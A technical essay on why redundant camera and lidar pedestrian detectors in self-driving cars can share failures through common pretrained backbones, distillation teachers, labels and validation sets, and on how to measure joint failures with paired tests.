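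Two backbones with different objectives can be trained on the same main image collection. *Scaling Language-Free Visual Representation Learning* (2025) describes self-supervised models trained on the images of MetaCLIP, an image-text dataset drawn from 15 snapshots of a public web archive. If a carmaker paired one of these models with the MetaCLIP backbone, the two channels would differ in objective but share training images, although the evidence on ImageNet errors favours changing the images first.

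Two image collections with no photographs in common can still be short of the same objects if one model helped to choose both. Siméoni and colleagues used DINOv2's features to sort about 17 billion Instagram images into clusters, then sampled from the clusters so that each visual concept was fairly represented. This raises a rare object's share of the collection only if DINOv2 separates it from common objects. If mobility scooters fall into the same clusters as motorcycles, the scooters stay rare in the final collection.

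*Vision Pretraining for Dense Spatial Perception* (2026) describes another backbone whose developers used DINOv2 in this way. They retrieved about 143 million images from a pool of 2 billion by searching for images similar to those in public datasets, including the Cityscapes street scenes. They also added 1.46 million Mapillary images directly, so this backbone and DINOv3 share street photographs as well as a selection model. It is unknown how much a shared selection model contributes to joint failures, but it probably contributes less than a shared checkpoint does.

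Training one channel from scratch removes these links as long as its task data exclude the public street images used to pretrain the other channel's backbone.

### Models that copy other models

Distillation trains one network, the student, to reproduce the outputs of another, the teacher. The two can have different architectures and no weights in common.

NVIDIA's RADIO backbones learn from several teachers at once. Heinrich, Ranzinger and colleagues (2026), in *RADIO1D*, describe the method. For each image, the student's backbone produces one summary vector and a feature vector for each of N image patches. A small adapter network for each teacher t converts these vectors into that teacher's format. The loss for the teacher is

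Lₜ = D(summary) + (1/N) Σ D(patch)

where D measures the difference between the converted student vector and the teacher's own, and the sum runs over the patches. The total loss is Σ λₜLₜ, where λₜ sets each teacher's influence. No term in this loss rewards the student for being right where its teachers are wrong.

C-RADIOv4, released in January 2026, was trained to imitate three teacher models: SigLIP 2, DINOv3 and SAM 3, which outlines objects named in a text query. *C-RADIOv4 (Tech Report)* (Ranzinger, Heinrich et al., 2026) reports that the larger version has 631 million weights and scores 55.2 on a standard segmentation benchmark, compared with 55.9 for a DINOv3 model more than ten times its size. That makes it attractive for cars, and developers have already used earlier RADIO models in autonomous vehicles. But if a carmaker pairs C-RADIOv4 with DINOv3 or SigLIP 2 for diversity, one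 channel will use a model trained to imitate the other's.

Students can copy a teacher's defects as well as its skills. Ranzinger and colleagues found that the teachers' features contain fixed noise patterns, such as "holes" along the image border in SigLIP 2. Without a countermeasure, the student learns to reproduce this noise, and some of it reaches the student's backbone. To prevent this, they give the student and teachers differently shifted crops, so that the student can't infer a patch's position in the teacher's view. Shifting the crop would not remove a blind spot that depends on what the image shows, such as a failure to detect a person lying down.

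The copying is also imperfect, which can help. SAM 3's public demonstration failed on the query "person", but worked when Ranzinger and colleagues replaced its backbone with C-RADIOv4. They suggest that a slight difference in the features moved a score across a threshold. However, the replacement lowered the average score on a broader benchmark from 54.1 to 44.7. They did not count how often student and teacher fail on the same images, which a carmaker would need to know.

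Two student models trained with the same teachers are also related. *SigLino* (2025) and *ViTok* (2026) both describe backbones trained with SigLIP 2 and DINOv3 as teachers, and some of the *ViTok* models also started from DINOv3 weights. The *SigLino* experiments show how much a student's abilities depend on its teachers. When outlining the object that a phrase describes, students scored 40.7 with only SigLIP 2 as a teacher, 45.1 with only DINOv3, and 54.7 with both.

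Models in the same family can also share a teacher. Meta distilled the smaller DINOv3 models from the 7-billion-weight version, and some of them are convolutional networks rather than transformers. A pair of channels using one of each would have different architectures, but both models would have learned from the same teacher.

Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes adapting one foundation model into large teachers for driving, simulation and evaluation, then distilling each into a smaller student. A separate onboard layer checks every path the driving model generates. Waymo calls this layer independent but does not say whether it has its own perception. If it relied on the driving model's list of objects, it could not catch a collision with a pedestrian missing from that list.

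### Objectives that overlap

SigLIP 2 adds several tasks to image-text matching, and some are close to DINOv3's. After 80% of training, it adds self-distillation and a form of masked prediction in which the network predicts features, rather than pixels, for half of the patches (Tschannen, Gritsenko and colleagues, *SigLIP 2*, 2025). DINOv3's main losses are of the same two kinds, although SigLIP 2 keeps its text losses throughout.

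DINOv3 and SigLIP 2 are not yet interchangeable. Heinrich and colleagues found that DINOv3's features follow the shapes of objects, while SigLIP 2's are noisier and more fragmented. They infer that the losses added to SigLIP 2 do not fully recover DINO-like features. Mai and colleagues' hybrids also suggest that the two backbones' features differ, but different features are only weak evidence that the backbones make different errors.

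The SigLIP 2 version matters too. Tschannen and colleagues weighted the added losses differently for each model size and left them out of the NaFlex versions, which preserve an image's proportions. A NaFlex model might therefore be more independent of DINOv3 than a standard SigLIP 2 model, though nobody has tested this.

Other models also influenced SigLIP 2's training. A detector labelled the image regions used in the captioning tasks. Near the end of training, a larger SigLIP 2 model helped choose which half of the candidate images the smallest models trained on at each step, although the smallest models were not trained to match its outputs.

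Later training can make a backbone more like models from a different family. Heinrich and colleagues measured how similar the features at different positions in an image were. Before fine-tuning, C-RADIOv4's features had an average similarity of 0.281 and a pattern like DINOv3's. After fine-tuning as part of a vision-language model, the average fell to 0.035 and the pattern looked more like SigLIP 2's. A supplier's records should therefore cover training after download as well as the original checkpoint.

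### Lidar networks taught by image models

Labelling every point in a lidar scan is slow, so researchers often pretrain lidar networks on the features of an image backbone. *TOLiD* (Mahendran, Priyasad and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual procedure. A car records camera images and lidar scans together. A frozen image backbone computes features for each image, and the known sensor positions determine where each lidar point falls in the image. The lidar network learns to produce the image feature at that position from the lidar points alone, so it can run without a camera afterwards.

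In *ReHaSP* (2026), for example, the lidar network for nuScenes receives only point coordinates and learns to match DINOv2 features. When a point appears in several images, its target is the average of the features from those images.

A lidar channel and a camera channel can start from related or even identical image weights if both are built on DINOv2. The lidar channel in *TOLiD* includes a transformer that starts from DINOv2's weights and has a larger DINOv2 as its teacher. *ViCo3D* (2026) uses DINOv2 itself in a lidar-based detector, alongside a branch designed for point clouds.

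Some evidence suggests that an image model's weaknesses carry over to lidar. *Improving Multimodal Distillation for 3D Semantic Segmentation under Domain Shift* (2025) compared lidar networks distilled from DINOv2 with ones distilled from SAM, an earlier version of SAM 3. Earlier work on images had found SAM worse than DINOv2 at describing objects and combining the meanings of several objects. The lidar networks distilled from SAM were also worse at recognising what the points belonged to. This is a difference in average performance, so it doesn't show that teacher and student miss the same objects.

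A lidar network trained to copy an image model's features should inherit some of its faults more easily than others. With a squared-error loss, the network's best output for a given pattern of lidar points is the average image feature for that pattern. Suppose the image model recognises standing pedestrians by day but not at night. Their lidar points look similar at both times, so the average still carries information about a person. But if the image model fails to recognise people lying down even in daylight, the lidar network has no correct features to copy for them. The lidar network may therefore still protect against failures in darkness, but offer less protection against failures on unusual postures or objects.

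Full fine-tuning seems to reduce the teacher's influence. Mahendran and colleagues compare seven image-to-lidar methods on nuScenes, scoring segmentation from 0 to 100. Scores ranged from 35.9 to 71.7 with the lidar network frozen, and from 74.5 to 78.4 after full fine-tuning on all the labels. A particular fault could still survive fine-tuning if the task data never expose it, as the planted yellow square survived in image networks.

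A team can avoid the link by training the lidar network from scratch or pretraining it on point clouds alone. Mahendran and colleagues note that such pretraining captures shape and structure but lacks the richer information about objects that image models provide, so the resulting network may be less accurate. Choosing a teacher unrelated to the camera backbone is a less complete remedy.

### Labels and labelling models

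The channels still share labels under all four design choices. The nuScenes dataset uses one set of three-dimensional boxes for every sensor. *nuScenes Revisited* (Fong, Liong and colleagues, 2025) reports that the dataset's creators discarded boxes containing no lidar or radar points, because the objects were probably hidden or far away. MMDetection3D, a toolkit for training three-dimensional object detectors, generally applies the same rule.

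A distant pedestrian may be visible in the image even though no laser pulse or radar echo returned from them. If the pedestrian has no labelled box, the camera network learns to treat them as background, and the test does not record a miss when the detector overlooks them. Cao and colleagues' joint miss counts, which are based on nuScenes labels, therefore probably leave out some objects that only a camera could have found. Fong and colleagues acknowledge that some labelled objects are invisible to the camera, which creates the opposite bias by unfairly lowering camera-only scores.

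An existing model can also influence which images people label. For nuImages, a companion dataset of 93,000 photographs, the creators chose about three quarters of the images partly because an object detector was uncertain about them. This finds difficult cases efficiently, but it can miss people whom the detector confidently overlooks. Two camera channels trained on nuImages could both lack examples of such people.

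Large fleets record too much data for people to label it all. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) describes automatic labelling models that categorise driving data before the company retrains its own models. An offline labeller can be larger than any model on the car and can use later frames, so its labels may be better than either channel's output. But two channels trained on those labels would both inherit the labeller's omissions, even if their sensors and backbones differed.

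A channel trained from scratch depends even more on these labels, which fits Bommasani and colleagues' surprising result on faces. A carmaker can weaken the link between the channels by giving each its own annotation guide and labelling model. It can also have one person label a sample from images alone and another label it from lidar alone, then examine every object that only one of them marked.

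### Shared validation images

Teams usually train many versions of a detector and keep the one that scores best on a validation set. If both channels use the same set, its gaps influence both choices.

Suppose half of each team's candidate detectors can detect wheelchair users, but the validation set contains no wheelchair users. If validation scores are unrelated to this ability, there is a 25% chance that both teams choose a detector that misses wheelchair users. Now suppose the set contains many litter bins, and detectors that ignore low, wide shapes raise fewer false alarms. If the same detectors also ignore wheelchair users, both teams will tend to choose them, and the chance that both chosen detectors miss wheelchair users approaches 100%.

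Backbone developers do similar selection before either team downloads a model. Siméoni and colleagues compared ways of choosing DINOv3's training images by measuring performance on ImageNet and several other benchmarks. Heinrich and colleagues made design choices for RADIO1D using ADE20K, a collection of labelled scenes that *ViTok* also uses for evaluation. In *DINOv2* (2023), the developers built the pretraining collection from web images similar to those in established datasets, taking four neighbours for every ImageNet-22k image. Competing backbones have therefore passed many of the same tests, which are weak evidence of how well they detect dim pedestrians at the edge of a street scene.

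Automatic evaluation can create a closer link between a model and its tests. Waymo warns that without a discerning evaluation model, its driving model risks "grading its own homework", but both models come from the same foundation model. The larger version of the evaluator also builds evaluation datasets automatically, so a situation that the foundation model represents poorly could be missing from the tests as well. Waymo also uses human judgement and rider feedback, which may catch some of these cases.

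Choosing a pair for its low joint failure rate introduces another bias. A dozen backbones form 66 pairs. If every pair had an expected 30 joint failures on the test set and the counts varied independently, the lowest count would be about 18, or 40% below average, by chance alone. The bias would be smaller in practice because pairs that share a backbone have related counts, but the team still needs to measure the chosen pair on images that weren't used to select it.

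### An ancestry check for a camera and a lidar

Suppose a carmaker buys a camera detector from one supplier and a lidar detector from another. The camera detector is a fully fine-tuned C-RADIOv4. The lidar detector started from random weights, learned to reproduce DINOv2 features, and then trained on the carmaker's data. The sensors, architectures and weights all differ. An engineer asks both suppliers for the same records and uses published reports to fill in what is missing.

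| Record | Camera channel | Lidar channel | Common origin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint version, file hash and starting weights | C-RADIOv4, larger version | Supplier's own network | No shared file |
| Teachers, and the models behind them | SigLIP 2, DINOv3 and SAM 3 | DINOv2 | No shared teacher |
| Models that selected or labelled pretraining data | DINOv2 for DINOv3, a detector for SigLIP 2 | Not supplied | DINOv2 appears in both histories |
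| Pretraining images | WebLI, Instagram, ImageNet, Mapillary and others | DINOv2's web images, then driving recordings | ImageNet and images similar to it |
| Annotation guide and labelling models | Carmaker's 3D boxes | The same boxes | All task labels |
| Validation images and number of models compared | Carmaker's test drives, 40 models | The same drives, 25 models | The whole validation set |

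The first two rows show no link between the channels, but the third shows that DINOv2 was a teacher for the lidar network and was used to select training photographs for one of the camera backbone's teachers. This link is fairly weak, because the camera backbone did not learn to reproduce DINOv2's features. It would be much stronger if the supplier had used the original RADIO model, AM-RADIO, because DINOv2 was one of its teachers. The record therefore needs to state which RADIO model was used.

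The last two rows are more urgent because the labels and validation images affect both finished detectors directly. The carmaker can have a separate team relabel part of the data for one channel, and it can keep a final test set that neither supplier has seen. It could also ask the lidar supplier for a version pretrained without image features, then compare the two channels' joint miss rate with the current lidar version and with the new one.

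If a supplier can't provide a record of a model's origin, the engineer should assume that the channels share an origin until a test suggests otherwise. Because the known ancestor, DINOv2, is public, the engineer can run it on labelled street scenes, find the pedestrians whose features most resemble the background, and check whether both detectors miss them.

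## Comparing the four choices by benefit and cost

Each of the four design choices can make two channels' errors less correlated, but some also make a channel less accurate. Safety depends on the joint failure rate, which is a function of both error correlation and channel accuracy.

### When lower correlation is worth lower accuracy

Suppose two detectors each miss 1% of pedestrians and their error correlation (ρ) is 0.6. By the joint-failure formula, both miss the same pedestrian 0.60% of the time. If the carmaker replaces channel B with a detector that cuts ρ to 0.3 but misses 2% of pedestrians, the joint failure rate falls to 0.44%, a reduction of about a quarter. The gain shrinks as the new detector's miss rate rises, and disappears at about 3.7%.

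In practice, ρ and accuracy change together. If the carmaker kept the old channel B but made it miss another 2.7% of pedestrians at random, ρ would fall from 0.6 to about 0.31, while the joint failure rate would rise slightly, from 0.60% to 0.61%. The new detector at the break-even point is therefore no more useful than the old one with random errors added. When ρ and accuracy both fall, the loss of accuracy may be the only reason that ρ fell.

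Improving accuracy can reduce the joint failure rate as much as lowering correlation. If the miss rates of both original detectors halved and ρ stayed at 0.6, the joint failure rate would be 0.30%. Halving ρ without changing accuracy would give 0.31%.

The new detector could also increase false alarms. Suppose the same error rates and correlations apply to false alarms on empty roads, and the car brakes when either channel reports a pedestrian. The original pair would then brake unnecessarily in 1.4% of empty scenes, and the pair with the new detector would do so in 2.6%. If the car instead braked only when both channels reported a pedestrian, switching to the new detector would raise the rate of missed pedestrians from 1.4% to 2.6%.

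### Training networks to disagree

Developers can also try to lower ρ directly through the training loss. Gottschalk and colleagues did this with pairs of small networks that read handwritten letters, penalising each network for giving a high probability to the other's wrong answer. The strongest penalty lowered ρ to below 0.3 but cut average accuracy from 91% to about 72%. Two networks with 72% accuracy and a ρ of 0.3 would both be wrong on about 14% of letters, compared with about 6.5% for the pair trained without the penalty.

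A mild penalty worked better. The combined answer was the letter with the highest sum of the two networks' probabilities. Its accuracy started at 93.5% and peaked almost one point higher, when ρ was near 0.5. This is some benefit, but the accuracy of a combined answer doesn't measure how often at least one network was right.

Most of the improvement came on letters where the networks were already uncertain. In the most uncertain eighth of the test letters, the mild penalty lowered ρ from 0.44 to 0.07. In the four most confident eighths, ρ stayed at 0.96 or above. The penalty therefore barely reduced the confident shared errors, which are the more dangerous kind.

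With five networks, a moderate penalty raised the share of letters that at least one network read correctly from 96% to 97%. A penalty ten times as strong lowered it to 93%. The share that at least two networks read correctly fell from 94% to 78%, and the worst network read only 39% correctly.

Encouraging disagreement between networks does not seem to work better when the networks are larger. Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2023), in *Pathologies of Predictive Diversity in Deep Ensembles*, trained 574 ensembles using four methods of encouraging or discouraging disagreement. Encouraging it improved 73% of the ensembles of small networks. Among ensembles of large networks, it made 61% worse and had no significant effect on 29%. On ImageNet, the strongest setting for encouraging disagreement reduced the accuracy of an ensemble of three ResNet-18s from 71.5% to 70.2%.

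Their explanation is that training cannot single out the inputs a network will later get wrong, so it also pushes the networks to disagree where they are right. If two networks both correctly give "pedestrian" a probability of 99%, they can disagree more only if at least one moves away from the right answer. More accurate networks are right about more inputs, so this pressure can harm more of their answers. A safety channel should almost always be right, so it is a poor candidate for this kind of training.

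Disagreement can also be an artefact of the training. Jeffares, Crabbé and colleagues (2023), in *Joint Training of Deep Ensembles Fails Due to Learner Collusion*, studied networks trained together to minimise the error of their average prediction. For squared errors, the following identity holds:

error of the average = average error of the networks − diversity

Diversity here is the variance of the predictions around their average. Suppose a pedestrian is 20 metres away and two networks both estimate 20 metres. If one estimate shifts to 25 and the other to 15, the average is still 20. The networks' average squared error and their diversity both rise from 0 to 25, and the training loss does not change. Jeffares and colleagues call this effect learner collusion. It does no harm while the car averages the two estimates, but if the networks are used as redundant channels, each channel is now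 five metres off.

Jeffares and colleagues looked for this effect in four datasets with numerical targets. Subtracting a constant offset from each jointly trained network's predictions removed about half of the apparent diversity without changing the average prediction. Dropping some of the networks after training sharply increased the error, because the remaining offsets no longer cancelled. On ImageNet, joint training was 4 to 14 percentage points less accurate than separate training for all eight architectures tested.

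A redundant channel has to work when its partner fails, so developers who train two channels together should test each one alone. They should also list joint training as a possible common cause of failure, because each network's weights depend on the other's outputs. The four design choices avoid this problem because each team can train its own channel.

### The four choices side by side

The table compares the four choices using results from the earlier sections. The values of ρ come from different tasks and error rates, so they cannot be used to rank the choices.

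| Choice | Common cause removed | Measured effect | Accuracy cost | Data and other costs | Quality of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One channel from scratch | Shared checkpoint and its pretraining images | Clip art: ρ fell from 0.78 to 0.52, but joint failures rose 3%. Chest X-rays: joint failures fell 6% | 16 points on clip art, 1 to 3 on X-rays, almost none on COCO with at least 10,000 images | Thousands of labelled images and longer training | Moderate: direct counts, but one pair of each kind per task |
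| Different objectives | Shared checkpoint; shared images only if their source also changes | ImageNet: ρ fell from 0.76 to 0.65 with a new objective, and to 0.54 with new images too | 0.3 points among leading detectors on familiar images, up to 2.7 on shifted ones | No extra task data | Moderate: direct counts on photographs, none on street scenes |
| Full fine-tuning instead of freezing | Identical features, and faults that the task data expose | Less homogeneous failures than probing, but two fine-tuned networks still shared at least 70% of errors | Gained 2 points on familiar images, lost 7 on shifted ones | Examples of each fault to be corrected | Weak: no direct comparison of ρ for two channels doing the same job |
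| Different modalities | Conditions that affect only one sensor; usually the checkpoint too | Camera and lidar: ρ of 0.16 within 10 m, 0.51 beyond 50 m | Depends on the sensor: cameras found 52% to 57% of pedestrians, lidar 63% to 85% | A second sensor and its recordings | Moderate: real roads, but one pair and no two-camera baseline |

The share of one channel's errors that the other gets right is easier to compare. On clip art, a network trained from scratch corrected 14% of a fine-tuned network's errors, and a second fine-tuned network corrected 16%. On ImageNet, a retrained copy corrected 17% of ResNet-50's errors, SimCLR corrected 25%, and CLIP-S, which was also trained on different images, corrected 34%. Lidar found 36% of the pedestrians the camera detector missed, and 72% of all the objects the detector missed within 10 metres.

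An accurate partner still scores higher on this measure. The lidar detector was the better of the two, and the camera found only 27% of the pedestrians that lidar missed. Even so, lidar's close-range result is encouraging.

Changing the backbone has a smaller measured effect than adding a sensor but costs much less. Training from scratch makes sense mainly for a team with enough task data to match a pretrained detector. The choice between freezing and fine-tuning depends more on accuracy under distribution shift and on which faults the team can repair than on any known effect on ρ.

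Some of the evidence is also weaker than it looks. Klein and colleagues calculated confidence intervals for two influential benchmarks that compare networks with people, and found that many reported differences between vision models were not statistically significant. Li and colleagues trained a small layer on top of eight pretrained backbones for each of four image datasets, and found that backbones with high error rates on one dataset tended to have high error rates on the others. A weak backbone may therefore raise error rates in many products, but we can't tell from average error rates whether two channels fail on the same image.

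A carmaker should also avoid choosing a much weaker backbone just because it is different. Abe and colleagues assembled more than 1,000 ensembles from 304 separately trained networks. When the members were equally good, ensembles that mixed architectures and training methods did slightly better. The best ensembles used the strongest networks, even though these made very similar predictions. The study scored each ensemble's averaged predictions, so it does not show which pair would have the fewest joint failures.

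### Which combinations add something

Training one channel from random weights can make an unusual pretraining objective for the other unnecessary, because both choices remove the same cause of correlated errors. The channel trained from scratch shares no checkpoint with any pretrained backbone, so the team can pick the most accurate backbone for the other channel. The exception is a scratch channel trained on automatic labels, because the labelling model may be related to that backbone.

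Changing how each team fine-tunes adds little once the checkpoints differ. In experiments by Mustafa and colleagues, varying the fine-tuning settings as well as the pretraining raised accuracy from 76.8% to 77.1%, and varying the image alterations instead of those settings raised it to 77.6%. The 95% confidence intervals overlap, so chance may explain part of these gains.

A second broadly trained backbone may also add less if the first has already learned from a large and varied collection. Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues combined zero-shot ALIGN with each of two stronger models. Adding ALIGN raised the accuracy of an EfficientNet trained only on ImageNet from 80.9% to 84.9%, but raised that of BiT, which had learned from the much larger JFT collection, only from 82.9% to 83.2%. BiT's lower initial error rate explains little of the difference.

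Full fine-tuning can reduce the benefit of using different backbones. Training two different backbones on the same task data made their results more alike in one of the medical tasks Choi and colleagues studied. Teams that fine-tune two different backbones therefore have more reason to train each on separate labels and, if possible, separate images.

Different modalities and training from scratch complement each other better. Changing the sensor still leaves the two channels linked if an image model teaches the lidar network, and training that network from scratch removes this link. The camera channel can keep its pretrained backbone, so only the lidar channel loses accuracy. None of the studies cited here compares the joint failures of such a pair with those of a camera network and a lidar network taught by an image model.

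Adding more channels of the same kind improves reliability less than it would if their errors were independent. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, tested programs written by twelve language models for 224 problems. Majority votes among three versions achieved 43% of the reliability gain that independent versions would have given, and votes among five achieved 44%. When all the versions came from one model, the share fell below 30%. For a system of two channels that have equal error rates, and that fails only when both are wrong, this share is exactly 1 − ρ. The formula does not apply to majority votes, so it cannot be used to convert these percentages into values of ρ.

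Related channels can also outvote a better one. Bugaud (2026), in *Hidden Clones*, found that 17 vision-language models from eight families behaved like 2.5 to 3.6 independent voters. On 1.5% to 6.5% of the questions, a majority of models with correlated errors outvoted the best model, which was right. Voting within each family before voting across families raised accuracy on these questions by 18 to 26 percentage points. Similarly, in a car that takes a two-out-of-three vote among one lidar channel and two camera channels on related backbones, the camera channels can make the same error and outvote a correct lidar channel.

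### A paired test for two channels

A carmaker can compare candidate pairs by running both channels of each pair on the same recorded encounters. For each encounter, it records whether each channel failed, the conditions and the software versions. A failure should mean that the channel detected the pedestrian too late for the car to stop, so that the same standard applies to both channels.

Separate failure rates for night, rain and snow are not enough to tell whether both channels fail on the same inputs, even if both do badly in the same conditions. Using census data, Bommasani and colleagues found that their models failed the same person more often than chance would predict, although the failures looked almost independent when they compared average failure rates across racial groups.

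Suppose the test covers 10,000 encounters and finds 30 joint failures. The 95% confidence interval for the expected number is roughly 20 to 43, so the joint failure rate is probably between 0.20% and 0.43%. If each channel failed 100 times, the failure correlation ρ is about 0.29, but it could range from about 0.19 to 0.42 because of uncertainty in the joint count alone. Splitting these hypothetical results by condition is more informative.

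| Condition | Encounters | Joint failures | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 9,300 | 12 | 0.13% | 0.07% to 0.23% |
| Heavy rain | 500 | 18 | 3.6% | 2.1% to 5.6% |
| Snow | 200 | 0 | 0% | 0% to 1.8% |
| All | 10,000 | 30 | 0.30% | 0.20% to 0.43% |

Heavy rain accounts for 5% of the encounters and 60% of the joint failures. There were no joint failures in snow, but the test included too few snow encounters to rule out a rate six times the overall average. The overall rate also depends on the mix of conditions in the test. If the car met heavy rain in 1% of real encounters and never drove in snow, its expected joint failure rate would be about 0.16%.

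The same test should include encounters that neither team used for training, such as those from a new city, another season or a car with a dirty camera. Results under distribution shift should be reported in separate rows, because combining them with results from a large number of familiar scenes would hide them.

Klein and colleagues describe a simple way to calculate intervals for measures such as κ or ρ. They draw inputs at random from the test set, with replacement, to make a new set of the same size, keeping both channels' results for each input. They recalculate the measure on the new set, repeat the process many times and take the middle 95% of the values as the interval. For driving data, it is safer to draw whole drives than single frames because neighbouring frames are nearly identical. The method fails when the test set contains no joint failures, since every new set will contain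 none. An exact binomial interval, as in the snow row, avoids this problem.

Using the same encounters also makes it easier to compare an old pair of channels with a new one. The exchange at the start of this section would cut the expected joint failures in 10,000 encounters from 60 to 44. If the carmaker tested the two pairs on different encounters, a gap this large would occur by chance about one time in seven. If it instead tested both pairs on the same encounters, and 35 joint failures were common to both, only the old pair would fail on 25 encounters and only the new pair on 9. A split this uneven would occur by chance only about one time in a hundred.

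Such an interval covers chance in the choice of encounters but not in training, and another training run with a different random seed might give a different result. A team that wants to know whether a kind of backbone lowers ρ, rather than whether one finished pair is better, has to train several networks of each kind. It can then calculate intervals as *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* does, by resampling models instead of pairs. That study's 38 models form 703 pairs, but each model appears in 37 of them, so the pairs are not independent.

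For three or more channels, a carmaker can apply the test that Ron and colleagues took from Knight and Leveson. It compares the number of inputs on which at least two channels fail with the number expected if the channels failed independently. Three independent channels with 1% error rates would produce about three such inputs in 10,000, so thirty would be overwhelming evidence against independence.

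In *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, Ghanem (2026) proposes a similar procedure for AI systems that write and check software. He argues that developers should measure independence separately for each type of fault, because a checker may fail independently of the AI that wrote the program on one type but share its blind spots on another. For pedestrian detectors, the types could include people lying down, wheelchair users and people partly hidden by a parked car. The paper reports no experiments. Its ρ is a ratio that equals 1, rather than 0, when failures are independent.

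Ghanem also recommends repeating the measurement whenever either model changes. An update that improves both detectors can still increase their joint failures if both learn the same new shortcut. Rerunning recorded encounters takes little work because the labels already exist, but a team that keeps adjusting its detectors to one test set will eventually overfit them, so it should regularly replace part of the set. If the team retrains a channel on joint failures from the test, it should remove those encounters from later tests.

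### Using the result in a dependent failure analysis

In a dependent failure analysis, a paired test can show that a suspected common cause matters. To examine a shared checkpoint, for instance, the team can compare two pairs of channels that differ only in whether the channels within each pair share a checkpoint. If the pair with separate checkpoints has clearly fewer joint failures at the same accuracy, that is evidence that the shared checkpoint was a common cause and that replacing it helped.

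Without such a comparison, engineers cannot tell the cause from the joint failure count. Thirty joint failures could come from the backbone, the task labels, the weather or pedestrians that no sensor could see. Engineers need to inspect the failures and may need to change one component at a time.

The test can also provide evidence against a claim of independence based on how the work was organised. Ghanem notes that IEEE 1012, a standard for checking software, defines independence in technical, managerial and financial terms. Two organisations can meet that definition and still license the same model. In the invented test, independent channels would be expected to fail together about once, so thirty joint failures would refute the claim, however separate the suppliers are.

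Counting joint failures by condition can support a limit on the conditions in which the car drives itself. In the invented results, excluding heavy rain would remove 18 of the 30 joint failures. The developer would also have to show that the car recognises heavy rain in time to hand over control or stop safely.

An analyst can conclude much less from a good result. Even if the test had found no joint failures in 10,000 encounters, the true rate could be as high as about 0.03% at 95% confidence. That is three times the rate expected from independent channels with 1% error each, and far too high to justify treating the channels as independent in a calculation for rare accidents. The test also would not reveal a weakness that its encounters never trigger, such as one an attacker planted in the checkpoint. The analyst therefore still has to list the shared checkpoint as a possible cause and explain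 how the design controls it.
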